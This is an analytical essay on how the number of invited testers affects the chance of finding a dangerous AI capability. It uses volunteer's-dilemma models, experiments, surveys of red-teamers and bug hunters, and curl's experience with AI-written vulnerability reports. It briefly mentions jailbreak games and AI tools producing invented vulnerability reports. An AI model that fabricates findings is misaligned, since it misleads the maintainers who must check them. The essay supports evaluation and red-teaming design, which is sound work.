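That would weaken the crowdsearch effect, because P falls only when people hold back. In the earlier case with evenly spread costs and a $1,000 prize, inviting a second person lowers P from 100% to 89% because each then searches with probability 67%. If each searched 20% more often than that, with probability 80%, P would be 96%, a fall of 4 percentage points instead of 11.

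Over-entry could have the opposite effect if only the weaker testers were overconfident. In the earlier example with one strong tester, a specialist with a search cost of $10 never leaves, because at most 36 weak testers find it worth joining. If weak testers kept joining anyway, the 78th would drive the specialist out. By then P would be about 99%, and losing the specialist would lower it by less than one percentage point.

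People may also compete for reasons that have little to do with the prize. Boudreau and colleagues' model, fitted to TopCoder, implies that contestants would score about 138 points, roughly half the actual average, with no reward for their rank. Whether people search more because they enjoy it or because they make a mistake matters little to a sponsor at first. It matters later because people who keep losing money may stop entering, while those who enjoy the search have no reason to stop.

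In an early laboratory experiment by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, average effort was close to the prediction, but individual effort varied widely. A sponsor with two testers could therefore get two who barely try. It is much less likely that all the testers in a group of ten would barely try, a practical advantage of larger groups that average effort does not show.

### Has anyone seen the chance of discovery fall?

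None of these studies observed a fall in the chance that anyone finds an object. The TopCoder studies found that average scores fell as the number of competitors in a room grew. The best score also fell on standard problems, but somebody would usually solve those problems, so the drop reflects lower quality or speed. The HackerOne data are counts of bugs that researchers found in programmes with plenty of bugs. The strongest claims about very large contests come from simulations.

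Famous contest successes don't show whether adding competitors helped. In 2000 the mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a mine in Ontario. Boudreau and colleagues report that more than 1,400 people took part and identified 44 productive new targets. There was no contest for a comparable mine with fewer people invited, so nobody can say whether a hundred people would have done as well.

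To test this directly, researchers would need to hide the same kind of object in many systems, invite randomly chosen numbers of people, and record every failure as well as every success. Detecting most of the predicted falls would take a very large number of contests. In the published example with mostly high costs, P falls from 31.06% with two invitees to 29.17% with four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 9,200 contests of each size. They would need only about 95 of each size to detect the 20-point fall in the example with one strong tester. Not having observed a fall is therefore weak evidence that small falls never happen. Large falls would be much easier to detect, but only if somebody recorded the contests in which nobody found anything.

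On TopCoder, extra rivals did not lower the best score on problems that combined several fields, because the extra variety made up for the discouragement of facing more rivals. This is the most relevant measured result for someone planning a capability search, since a developer needs one tester to succeed and the best result therefore matters more than the average. As with those problems, neither the developer nor the testers may know in advance which approach will work, and the task may combine different kinds of knowledge. For example, finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes both knowledge of biology and skill at getting answers from the model.

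That result applies to testers who have already agreed to take part. A better guide to whether testers join is the finding that bounty hunters respond only weakly to higher rewards, and it too suggests that crowding out is modest. But neither result comes from scarce specialists deciding whether to give up well-paid work for an uncertain prize. To find out how these specialists respond to more competitors, a sponsor would have to tell some of them that it had invited five people and others that it had invited fifty, and record who declined.

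## Testers who are not working only for the prize

A specialist who turns down an uncertain bounty may still test a model for a fee, because they enjoy solving puzzles, or because they want someone to find the danger before release. Inviting more testers weakens some of these reasons but not others, so its effect on the specialist depends on which reasons matter most to them.

### One entry condition

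Let r stand for whatever a tester gets from taking part, regardless of what anyone finds. It includes a flat fee and participation motives such as enjoyment and learning. V is the prize, as before, and b is the outcome motive, the amount it would be worth to the tester for anybody at all to find the capability. If K is the number of other testers who find it, a tester with finding probability q and search cost c will search if

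r + Vq × E[1/(1 + K)] + bq × Pr(K = 0) ≥ c.

The middle term is the expected prize when one finder, chosen at random, is paid, where E is the average over the possible values of K. The last term is smaller than one might expect because a tester who wants the danger found is just as happy if someone else finds it. Their own search therefore makes a difference only when they succeed and everyone else fails.

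Suppose q is 0.1 for every tester and the prize is $25,000. One tester also values the discovery itself at $25,000 and taking part at $500.

| Testers who search | From taking part | Expected prize | Expected value of making the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $500 | $1,628 | $969 |
| 50 | $500 | $497 | $14 |

If searching costs this tester $2,000, they will search in a group of ten, where the three rewards total about $3,100, but not in a group of fifty, where the rewards total about $1,000. A fee of $2,000 would get them to search regardless of the group's size.

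As more testers join, the outcome motive shrinks faster than the expected prize. A tester who finds the capability at the same time as two others still has a one-in-three chance of being paid, but the other two would have revealed the danger anyway. So replacing testers who want the prize with testers who want the danger found does not remove the problem. Flat fees and enjoyment do remove it if r covers the whole search cost. If r covers only part of that cost, the rest has to come from rewards that other testers can reduce. People who enjoy the search enough to do it for nothing are those with zero or negative costs in the crowdsearch model.

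### When everyone wants the danger found

Suppose several government institutes could test the same model for the same capability. Each wants somebody to find it but would prefer to spend its own staff time on something else. Diekmann (1985) described this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In his game, one volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits everybody, but whoever volunteers has to give something up. Each player would rather leave it to someone else, and if they all do, nobody gets the benefit.

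Diekmann's volunteer always succeeds, whereas a tester succeeds only with probability q. To adapt the game, suppose n testers have the same cost c and the same outcome motive b, with no fee or prize, and each searches with probability p. The other n − 1 testers all miss with probability (1 − qp)^(n−1). If testers sometimes search and sometimes don't, the two choices must be equally good for them, which means that

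bq(1 − qp)^(n−1) = c.

Dividing by bq gives (1 − qp)^(n−1) = c/qb. The whole group fails with probability (1 − qp)^n, which is the same expression raised to the power n/(n − 1):

probability of failure = (c/qb)^(n/(n−1)).

Since c/qb is less than 1 and the exponent falls towards 1 as the group grows, the probability of failure rises towards c/qb.

This formula applies only once the group is large enough that testers sometimes choose not to search. Suppose a search costs $2,000, q is 0.2 and each tester values the discovery at $50,000, so c/qb is 0.2. In a group of eight, the other seven all miss 21% of the time, so each tester's search is worth $2,097 and everyone searches. In a group of nine, if everyone else searched, a tester's own search would be worth only $1,678, less than it costs.

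| Testers invited | Chance each searches | Expected number of searchers | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 59.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 8 | 83.2% |
| 9 | 91% | 8.2 | 83.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 | 83.3% |
| 20 | 41% | 8.1 | 81.6% |
| 100 | 8% | 8.1 | 80.3% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 8.0 | 80.0% |

P peaks at nine testers and then falls towards 80%. The expected number of searchers hardly changes, but the actual number varies more in a larger group, and a shortfall lowers P more than an equally large surplus raises it. If the testers could agree on which eight of them should search, P would stay at 83.2% however many testers were on the list. None of the eight would gain by dropping out, and no other tester would gain by joining.

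When a capability is hard to find, inviting more testers can lower P only slightly. The failure formula can also be written as (c/qb)(1 − qp), which always lies between (c/qb)(1 − q) and c/qb. These limits differ by c/b, so P cannot fall from its peak by more than that, which is four percentage points in this example. And c/b cannot exceed q, because otherwise even a lone tester would not take part. If each tester has a 2% chance of finding the capability, extra invitations could therefore lower P by at most two percentage points.

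Low participation is a much more serious problem when each tester is unlikely to find the capability. With q at 0.02, searching alone would be worth only $1,000 to a tester who values the discovery at $50,000. That is half of what the search costs, so nobody would search. For P to stay at 80% or more in a large group, each tester would have to value the discovery at $500,000. A fee reduces how much testers must value the discovery to take part. In the example with q at 0.2, paying each tester $1,000 halves the remaining cost and raises the limit on P for a very large group from 80% to 90%.

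### If testers' costs differ

Real institutes differ in their staff and other work, and none knows exactly what another would give up to run a search. This usually reverses the prediction that a larger group does worse. Weesie (1994) showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that if people are uncertain enough about one another's costs and benefits, the chance that somebody acts may rise with group size.

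The entry threshold shows why. With private costs, a tester searches if their cost is at most c*, where

c* = qb × (1 − qF(c*))^(n−1).

As the group grows, c* falls and only people with low search costs keep searching, but a larger group contains more of these people. The next table compares testers who all have a cost of $2,000 with testers whose costs are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000, with q still at 0.2 and b at $50,000.

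| Testers invited | P if all costs are $2,000 | P if costs run from $0 to $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 83% | 74% |
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 50 | 81% | 91% |
| 100 | 80% | 94% |

Unequal search costs among testers considerably help a group of fifty but hurt a group of eight, because some of the eight find the search too expensive.

Adding invitees can still lower P, the chance that someone finds the object, even when testers are not working only for the prize. The probability of failure is c*(1 − x)/qb, where x is the chance that an invitee both searches and finds the object. When an extra invitee lowers the threshold c* by 1%, x falls by e%, where e is the elasticity of participation used earlier, and 1 − x rises by ex/(1 − x)%. P therefore rises with group size if and only if x(1 + e) is less than 1. For the three cost distributions considered earlier, this condition gives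 a value of q below which extra invitees always help.

| Cost distribution | Critical q if testers want the prize | Critical q if testers want the danger found |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.715 | 0.500 |
| Leaning towards high costs | 0.298 | 0.167 |
| Mostly near the maximum | 0.092 | 0.048 |

The critical values are lower for public-spirited testers than for bounty hunters, so the search has to be somewhat harder before a public-spirited group can start to do worse. But if each tester has a one-in-fifty chance of finding a capability, that chance is still well below all the critical values.

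*The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho* (Bergstrom, 2017) models travellers who pass someone in trouble one after another and decide whether to stop. If all travellers have the same preferences, then beyond a certain amount of traffic, more travellers make each one less likely to stop, and the average wait for help stays constant. More traffic does shorten the wait if stopping is a greater burden for some travellers than for others.

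Attitudes to uncertainty can also help larger groups succeed. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumes that people have some aversion to unknown odds. Among small groups, the chance of success may then fall as group size increases, but it reaches 100% in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

### Experiments on volunteering in groups

Experiments mostly confirm that individuals hold back in larger groups, but they give much less support to the claim that the group then does worse. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested both predictions in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. Some people volunteered far more readily than others, and choices were partly random, both of which help a group that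 needs only one volunteer.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment with 648 people in groups of up to about 100. Each person decided once whether to volunteer, and everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member did. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The predictions below come from Diekmann's equilibrium.

| Group size | Cost | Predicted chance of a volunteer | Share of people who volunteered | Groups with a volunteer |
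|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 65% | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | €8 | 28% | 20% | 41% |
| 15 | €5 | 52% | 20% | All six |
| 15 | €8 | 21% | 11% | All six |
| 39 | €5 | 51% | 23% | The only one |
| 39 | €8 | 20% | 23% | The only one |
| About 100 | €5 | 50% | 21% | The only one |
| About 100 | €8 | 20% | 18% | The only one |

The theory was nearly right about groups of three at the lower cost but badly wrong about large groups. About a fifth of people volunteered even when a hundred others could have. Only four groups had more than 15 people, but at a volunteering rate near 20%, a group of a hundred would almost certainly have at least one volunteer.

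If a fifth of invited testers searched regardless of group size, and each searcher had a 20% chance of success, the chance of finding the capability (P) would be 46% with 15 invitees and 98% with 100. But volunteers in these experiments gave up €8, a small sacrifice compared with a week of expert work. A higher cost noticeably reduced volunteering in the groups of three.

People in larger groups may also delay helping instead of refusing. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) gave each "victim" 20 points, and the victim lost one point a second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose how long to wait before helping if nobody else had.

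| Bystanders | Bystanders who chose to help at once | Bystanders who chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most bystanders in the larger groups were willing to help but hoped somebody else would go first. About 30% of participants never helped in any round. If the only bystander was one of them, the victim got no help, but a group of four rarely consisted entirely of such people. On average, help came after 5.6 seconds with one bystander and 3.2 seconds with four, though this difference could be due to chance.

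When a developer has a release date, an institute's delay can matter as much as its refusal. A bystander who waits ten seconds can still save half the victim's points, but an institute that waits two weeks to see whether another will take the job may have no time left for a serious search.

In all of these experiments, success is also certain once somebody acts. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) extends the volunteer's dilemma to cases where people may try to learn something and fail, and finds that adding people can then either raise or lower the chance of success. One volunteer is seldom enough in a search, so a developer needs to know how many people will do the work.

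### People who want to be the one who helps

Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. To find out how many, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (*Let Me, or Let George?*, 2017) formed groups in which all but one member received a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 so that this member ended up with as much money as the helper. Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first volunteer paid.

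Someone who cares only about the result should wait until the last moment, in case another person volunteers. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore classified people who volunteered at the first possible moment as "let-me-do-it" types. When helpers were anonymous, these types made up 22% of participants if helping cost $1 and 15% if it cost $4. The shares did not change detectably with the number of other people who could help.

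A few testers with motives besides the prize are enough when one person can do the whole job. If 15% of invitees have such motives, a group of twenty has a 96% chance of including at least one. But if each of them has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a capability, their efforts alone give the group a 26% chance of finding it. Bergstrom and colleagues likewise conclude that these people overcome the problem unless the task needs many people to take part.

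Testers who are not working only for the prize can have motives that affect the search differently. The satisfaction of having tried is a reward that belongs in r. But if a tester is satisfied only by being the first to find the capability, that motive works like a prize, because another tester can find it first.

### Two people checking the same system

Testers who take part may also do less work when they know someone else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured this in two experiments in which people handled several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. People who worked with a partner and expected to be evaluated only on the team's joint performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

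A 25% drop in each person's performance would not normally cancel out the benefit of adding a second person. If the partners' mistakes were independent, a pair would still beat a lone monitor unless the lone monitor caught about 89% of failures or more. So either the task was that easy, or the partners tended to miss the same failures. In a hard search, two independent testers whose individual chances of success fell from 10% to 7.5% would have a 14% chance between them, still better than one diligent tester's 10%.

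The loss of effort also went away when partners expected individual feedback. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Neither a prize nor a lack of enthusiasm explains this pattern, so it could appear among salaried staff and contractors on flat fees. They may feel less responsible when a colleague has the same job, so a flat fee may not secure full effort even though it removes rivalry over money.

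### Why people test AI models

Early red-teamers mostly tested models because they enjoyed it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released.

The participants included security researchers, a startup founder and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what the technology might do, and some worked in red-teaming or wanted to.

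Inie and colleagues recruited the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, so their sample was bound to include many enthusiasts. Apart from the professionals, most participants also spent only 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack. Enjoyment can easily be reason enough to spend an afternoon on an attack, but it may not be enough for two weeks of methodical work on laboratory protocols.

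Enjoyment also affects what people look for. Participants described games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or to recommend cannibalism. A developer cannot assume that volunteers who enjoy such games will work as hard to find a dangerous capability that is dull to test for.

People who study red-teaming gave a similar mixture of reasons in interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They mentioned seeing users get round safeguards, wanting to fill technical gaps, being influenced by their organisations and hoping to make models safer.

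Bug hunters, who look for flaws in ordinary software, value money most among the benefits of their work, but only by a small margin. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 159 of them to rate those benefits and turned the ratings into scores of relative importance (*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, 2023).

| Benefit | Score | Place in the entry condition |
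|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | V, when only the finder is paid |
| Learning | 0.170 | r |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | r |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | r or V, depending on who gets the credit |
| Altruism | 0.062 | b |
| Reputation | 0.048 | Mostly V |

The scores imply that a hunter would rate money above learning about 53% of the time, and above altruism about 75% of the time. Learning and enjoyment depend little on rivals, since a hunter who reports a flaw too late goes unpaid but has still learned from the work, so these motives should reduce crowding out. The low score for altruism suggests that the volunteer's dilemma is a minor concern in ordinary bug bounties, though people might care more about a model that could help make a pathogen.

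Hunters also rated what they consider when choosing a programme. The range of systems they may attack scored 0.156 and the expected reward 0.120, but saturation, meaning how many reports or hunters a programme already has, scored only 0.047. These ratings are more direct evidence of how rivals affect hunters than the movement of researchers between programmes on HackerOne, and they too suggest a modest effect. Some hunters do think about competition, since 12 of the 24 whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed preferred newer programmes, generally because they expected more undiscovered bugs. The survey reached active hunters, so it would miss anyone whom competition had already driven away.

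### When credit is the prize

Testers can be in a contest even when the sponsor offers no money. Gersbach and colleagues give the example of scientists working on the same open question. Whoever answers it first can publish, and may gain prestige, a higher salary and tenure. If being named as the first to find a dangerous capability would bring a tester $10,000 in later consulting work, that tester is competing for a $10,000 prize, whatever the sponsor pays. Credit for having done the work belongs in r instead, because another tester's success does not reduce it.

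The low score that bug hunters gave reputation may understate its practical value. Five interviewees said reputation brought them invitations to private programmes, and others said companies took unknown hunters less seriously. A hunter who cares little about platform points may still need them to earn money later.

Early red-teamers seem to have cared less about exclusive credit. They shared their methods freely and were careful to acknowledge other people's ideas. That could change as prizes and jobs come to depend on who found something first.

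### Whether rewards weaken other motives

Paying people for something they already enjoy might make them enjoy it less. A fee would then raise r in the entry condition by less than the amount paid, and a very small fee could even lower r. For example, if a volunteer values an evening of testing at $100 as a hobby and at nothing as a job, a $50 fee leaves them $50 worse off. A $2,000 fee would far outweigh the $100 loss, so this is mainly a risk with small fees.

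The survey of bug hunters cannot show whether payment weakens testers' other motives, because the hunters had all chosen a field that offers payment. They rated money, learning and enjoyment highly, so these motives can evidently coexist. Eight interviewees said that other motives mattered more to them than money, and one sometimes looked for unpaid programmes because bugs were easier to find there. To measure the effect of payment, a sponsor would have to offer it to some testers at random and compare how hard the two groups searched.

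The experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues gives some evidence about public recognition, which is also a reward. In some sessions, they announced who had paid to help. When helping cost $1, this raised the share who volunteered at once from 22% to 36%. Most of the added volunteers said afterwards that they would rather pay than let another volunteer pay, so there is no sign in their answers that recognition had spoiled their motives.

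When helping cost $4, recognition raised the share who volunteered immediately only from 15% to 19%. About half of the recognized volunteers said they would prefer somebody else to pay, compared with about a fifth of the anonymous ones. Recognition may therefore have attracted people who wanted to look generous more than they wanted to help. The numbers are small and the question was hypothetical, but a sponsor should not expect public thanks to make up for an expensive search.

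### Testers who need the developer's goodwill

A tester may also have a reason not to find or report anything. Outside organisations often depend on a developer for their next contract and access to its next model. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 a year from one developer and believes that an embarrassing report would add five percentage points to the chance of losing that income. Reporting would then cost the evaluator $5,000 on average. A flat fee does not offset this loss, because the evaluator is paid the same for a clean report.

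Withholding findings could lower P substantially. If ten evaluators each have a 20% chance of finding a capability and always report it, the developer has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If each reports only half of what it finds, that chance falls to 65%. Inviting ten more would bring it back to 88%, but only if the evaluators decide independently whether to report. All twenty might withhold a finding that would badly embarrass the developer.

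Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI testing. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They describe resistance and inertia within organisations as obstacles to this work. They also point out that companies have strong reasons to keep results private and that raising an ethical concern can become a personal liability. Most of the interviewees worked inside companies or universities, so their experience is only indirect evidence about outside evaluators.

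Bug hunters sometimes hold findings back. Two of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a possible bug if they expected a dispute about whether it fell within the programme's rules. They wanted to avoid the trouble of dealing with the company, a reason that would apply even if they were the only hunters invited.

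## Other ways a larger group can find less

A testing programme can find less after it grows even if no tester is competing for a prize or leaving the work to someone else. The developer may spread the same paid hours over more people, receive more reports than it can check, or give the larger group less access to the model.

Findings per tester can fall even while the success probability, P, is rising, so a fall alone does not show that something has gone wrong. More useful signs are how many invitees start, how long each one works and what happens to their reports.

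### The same hours spread over more people

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of outside testing. Each tester spends the first 20 hours learning how the model and the testing tools work, and then finds the capability at a rate of 0.002 per hour. With n testers, 1,000 − 20n hours are left for searching, so

P = 1 − e^(−0.002 × (1,000 − 20n)).

Ten testers have 800 productive hours between them, and P is 0.80. With forty testers, the productive hours fall to 200 and P falls to 0.33. With fifty, learning uses up the whole budget and leaves no time to search.

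This formula puts the best number of testers at one, with a P of 0.86, because it leaves out the gain from varied expertise. Suppose only one tester in five has the right background to find the capability, and the developer can't tell which. Those testers find it at a rate of 0.01 per productive hour and the rest never do, so the average rate is still 0.002.

| Testers | Productive hours each | P if all are equally suited | P if one in five has the right background |
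|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 86% | 20% |
| 5 | 180 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 80 | 80% | 69% |
| 20 | 30 | 70% | 66% |
| 40 | 5 | 33% | 32% |

A single tester is now unlikely to find the capability, because they probably have the wrong background. P peaks at 69% with about twelve testers. With forty, the variety of backgrounds hardly helps, because even a tester with the right background has only five hours to search.

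This drop happens only when testers split a fixed total, such as a shared computing budget. If ten testers equally split the 100 million tokens that the UK AI Security Institute used in its simulated cyberattacks, none of them can see what the model does with all 100 million. A release date doesn't have this effect, because it limits how long each person can work but an extra tester doesn't take time from the others.

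The outside evaluators mentioned earlier had between a few days and a few weeks. SecureBio reached preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Someone working eight hours a day would have 32 hours in that time, and 20 hours of learning would leave 12 for testing. SecureBio had tested OpenAI's earlier models, so it probably needed much less than 20 hours to learn. These periods are calendar time, so they don't show how many hours anyone worked.

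### More reports than anyone can check

A finding is useful only if someone at the developer recognises it. Open-source software projects have had trouble recognising real findings since people began using AI to write vulnerability reports.

The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program, offered bounties from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to its founder's posts collected with *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). In the earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as the project received many false reports written with AI. Of the first 32 reports that year, two were genuine and at least six were invented by AI (Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, May 9, 2025).

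Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the news site LWN, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. The project then stopped paying for reports.

Reports dropped at first, but by April their number had doubled again, and the confirmed share was back to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes another of Stenberg's posts. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, up from three or four a week in late summer 2025. For several days in October it got about ten a day (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). False reports had almost disappeared by then, as Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* (2026), and every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

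Better reports did not solve the overload. Each one takes hours to days to assess, and the good ones take longer, according to the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) described a case in which Anthropic scanned curl's code and emailed the maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. Acting on the last would have created the flaw it described. Thirteen days after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs still needed attention.

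Other organisations have had to filter reports or stop taking them:

- Google suspended its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Reports about the software supply chain were exempt.
- GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.
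- Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, partly so that more people can help to check them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). An AI developer could hardly do the same with a report about making pathogens.

These cases are good evidence of delay and exhausted reviewers, but curl did not find fewer vulnerabilities overall. In May it was on course to publish thirty before the middle of the year, and Stenberg expected at least twice that for 2026. The claim that weak reports can make reviewers miss a real one is an inference, though simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

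Suppose a developer has time to check 50 reports before a release and picks them at random. Each tester sends five reports, and if the tester has found the capability, one of the five is genuine. Each expert has a 10% chance of finding it, and each amateur has a 1% chance.

| Testers | Reports sent | Share checked | Chance that the developer checks a genuine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 50 | All | 65% |
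| 40 experts | 200 | A quarter | About 64% |
| 10 experts and 30 amateurs | 200 | A quarter | About 28% |

Adding thirty experts wastes money but does almost no harm, because the 50 reports that the developer checks contain about as many genuine ones as before. Thirty amateurs do a lot of harm, because they take up the reviewers' time and seldom have a genuine finding to report. P rises in both cases, since somebody is more likely to have found the capability, but the developer is less likely to know about it.

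This happens sooner when reports are harder to check. A developer can test a claimed universal jailbreak by running the prompt on a few questions. A claim that a model gives real help with a pathogen probably needs a specialist's time, so it would take far fewer of these reports to cause a backlog.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents may also keep entering a contest long after people have stopped, because their searches can cost so little. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. If a search for a $25,000 prize also cost $315, it would be worth running with only a 1.3% chance of winning.

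Agents also seem to find the easier flaws first. Over eight to ten months, several AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026 somebody scanned the code with Anthropic's Mythos, a newer model, and the report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's security team accepted one of them. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the smaller number partly to the earlier tools having had more and easier bugs to find. A person who searched the code after all these scans would also have fewer easy bugs left to find.

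It is less clear whether this lowers what skilled people earn. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had a backlog of reports, cut its reward for a medium-severity flaw from $1,843 to $297 in May 2026 (Lyons, *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, 2026), but the cut alone does not show that AI was the cause.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects routine findings to earn less, but she reports that payouts to researchers across the platform rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. In HackerOne's survey, 68% of respondents said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties (Zorz, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). HackerOne has a commercial interest in a healthy bounty market, and total payouts can rise while some specialists leave. Still, these figures suggest that skilled people have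 so far been more likely to move to harder work than to give up.

The people running the agents can also be skilled. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person (Stenberg, *A curl audit by Aisle*, 2026).

Agents could do more damage when the bounty is for a single hidden capability, because specialists have no harder prize to move to. Suppose ten specialists each have a one-in-ten chance of finding the capability and a search cost of $1,500. The prize is $25,000, and each specialist knows how many others are searching. If all ten search, each expects $1,628 in prize money, so they all take part and P is 65%. Now suppose agents enter, finish before any person does, and take the prize if they find the capability.

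| Agents' combined chance of success | Specialists who still search | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 65% |
| 20% | 6 | 57% |
| 30% | 4 | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 65% | 0 | 65% |

The agents lower P unless they are about as good as all ten specialists together. This is ordinary crowding out among people competing for a prize, except that the new rivals cost almost nothing to run. The example is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how specialists respond to agents in a bounty for a dangerous capability. If the specialists worked for a flat fee, all ten would search and the agents could only raise P.

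### Less access for a larger group

A developer that worries about leaks might let five trusted testers use a model without its safeguards but give a group of fifteen only the protected version. If each of the five has a 20% chance of finding the capability, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 67%. If the protected version cuts each tester's chance to 5%, the group of fifteen has only a 54% chance, and the developer would need 22 testers to match the group of five.

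There is little evidence that developers give larger groups more restricted access. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a single contracted organisation, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, while its bounty hunters attack models with safeguards. But the bounties exist to test those safeguards, so the difference in access may have nothing to do with group size.

A developer can give many people early access to a model, at least if it hides the model's identity or vets the users first. Large groups had access to unreleased models in both the public competition, which hid the models' identities, and the CBRN study, which vetted its teams.

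Someone offered access to a model may end up with less, as happened at curl. Anthropic had made Mythos available to a few selected companies and, through the Linux Foundation, to open-source projects. Stenberg accepted the offer and signed a contract, but after weeks of delay somebody else ran the model on curl and sent him a report. He was content with that because he had little time to explore the model himself. The reason he heard for the delay was a "hiccup" rather than a fear of leaks, and he was looking for bugs in curl, not evaluating the model.

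Public commitments might not stop a developer from reducing access. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks describe important actions with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard to predict what a company will do. Seven of the twelve frameworks also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might otherwise notice the reduction.

### Testers who search alike

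Overlap between testers is the least harmful of these problems. If two testers try exactly the same prompts, the second adds nothing, but the first still finds whatever they would have found alone. Overlap therefore cannot lower P unless it also changes what people do, for example by discouraging testers or filling the review queue with duplicates.

It can make a large group much less useful than it looks. Suppose all the testers rely on the same well-known methods, and there is a 40% chance that those methods can reveal the capability at all. If they can, each tester has a 25% chance of succeeding. A single tester's overall chance is 10%, the same as in the independent search, and for n testers

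P = 0.4 × (1 − 0.75^n).

| Testers | P if they search independently | P if they share the same methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% |

Going from ten testers to twenty raises the chance of finding the capability by 23 percentage points if they search independently, but by only two if they share their methods. With shared methods, the chance never passes 40%, no matter how many testers join. If twenty testers who shared methods found nothing, a regulator who used the formula for independent testers would be far too reassured.

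*Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (Korman and Rodeh, 2019) models people looking for a treasure in one of several boxes without knowing which boxes the others are checking. With two equally likely boxes and two searchers who can each open one, they always find the treasure if they coordinate, but only 75% of the time if each picks at random, because both may open the same empty box. A prize can reduce this overlap.

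Korman and Rodeh prove that two searchers can do no worse than this if the prize goes only to someone who finds the treasure alone, because that rule gives searchers a reason to look where others don't. For any number of searchers, the best coordinated plan is at most about 1.58 times as likely to succeed as searchers acting in their own interest under this rule. If simultaneous finders share the prize, the coordinated plan is at most twice as likely to succeed.

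In this model, everyone searches, and looking in a box takes no effort. If searching took a lot of effort, the rule that spreads people out could also keep them from searching, so the result isn't evidence against crowding out.

AI agents' searches may overlap more than people's do. Stenberg's slides mention duplicate reports from people running the same tools. Sprague makes a similar point about models trained on similar data and aimed at the same targets. A hundred copies of one agent could therefore add much less than a hundred independent searches, though neither source measures the overlap.

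### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a larger group did worse, a developer can compare that group's records with those of a smaller group that tested a similar model. The first thing to compare is how many invitees started, since only prize competition and shared responsibility give people a reason to stay away. Paying a flat fee that covers the search cost separates these two causes, because it removes competition for money but testers may still work less if they think a colleague will do the checking.

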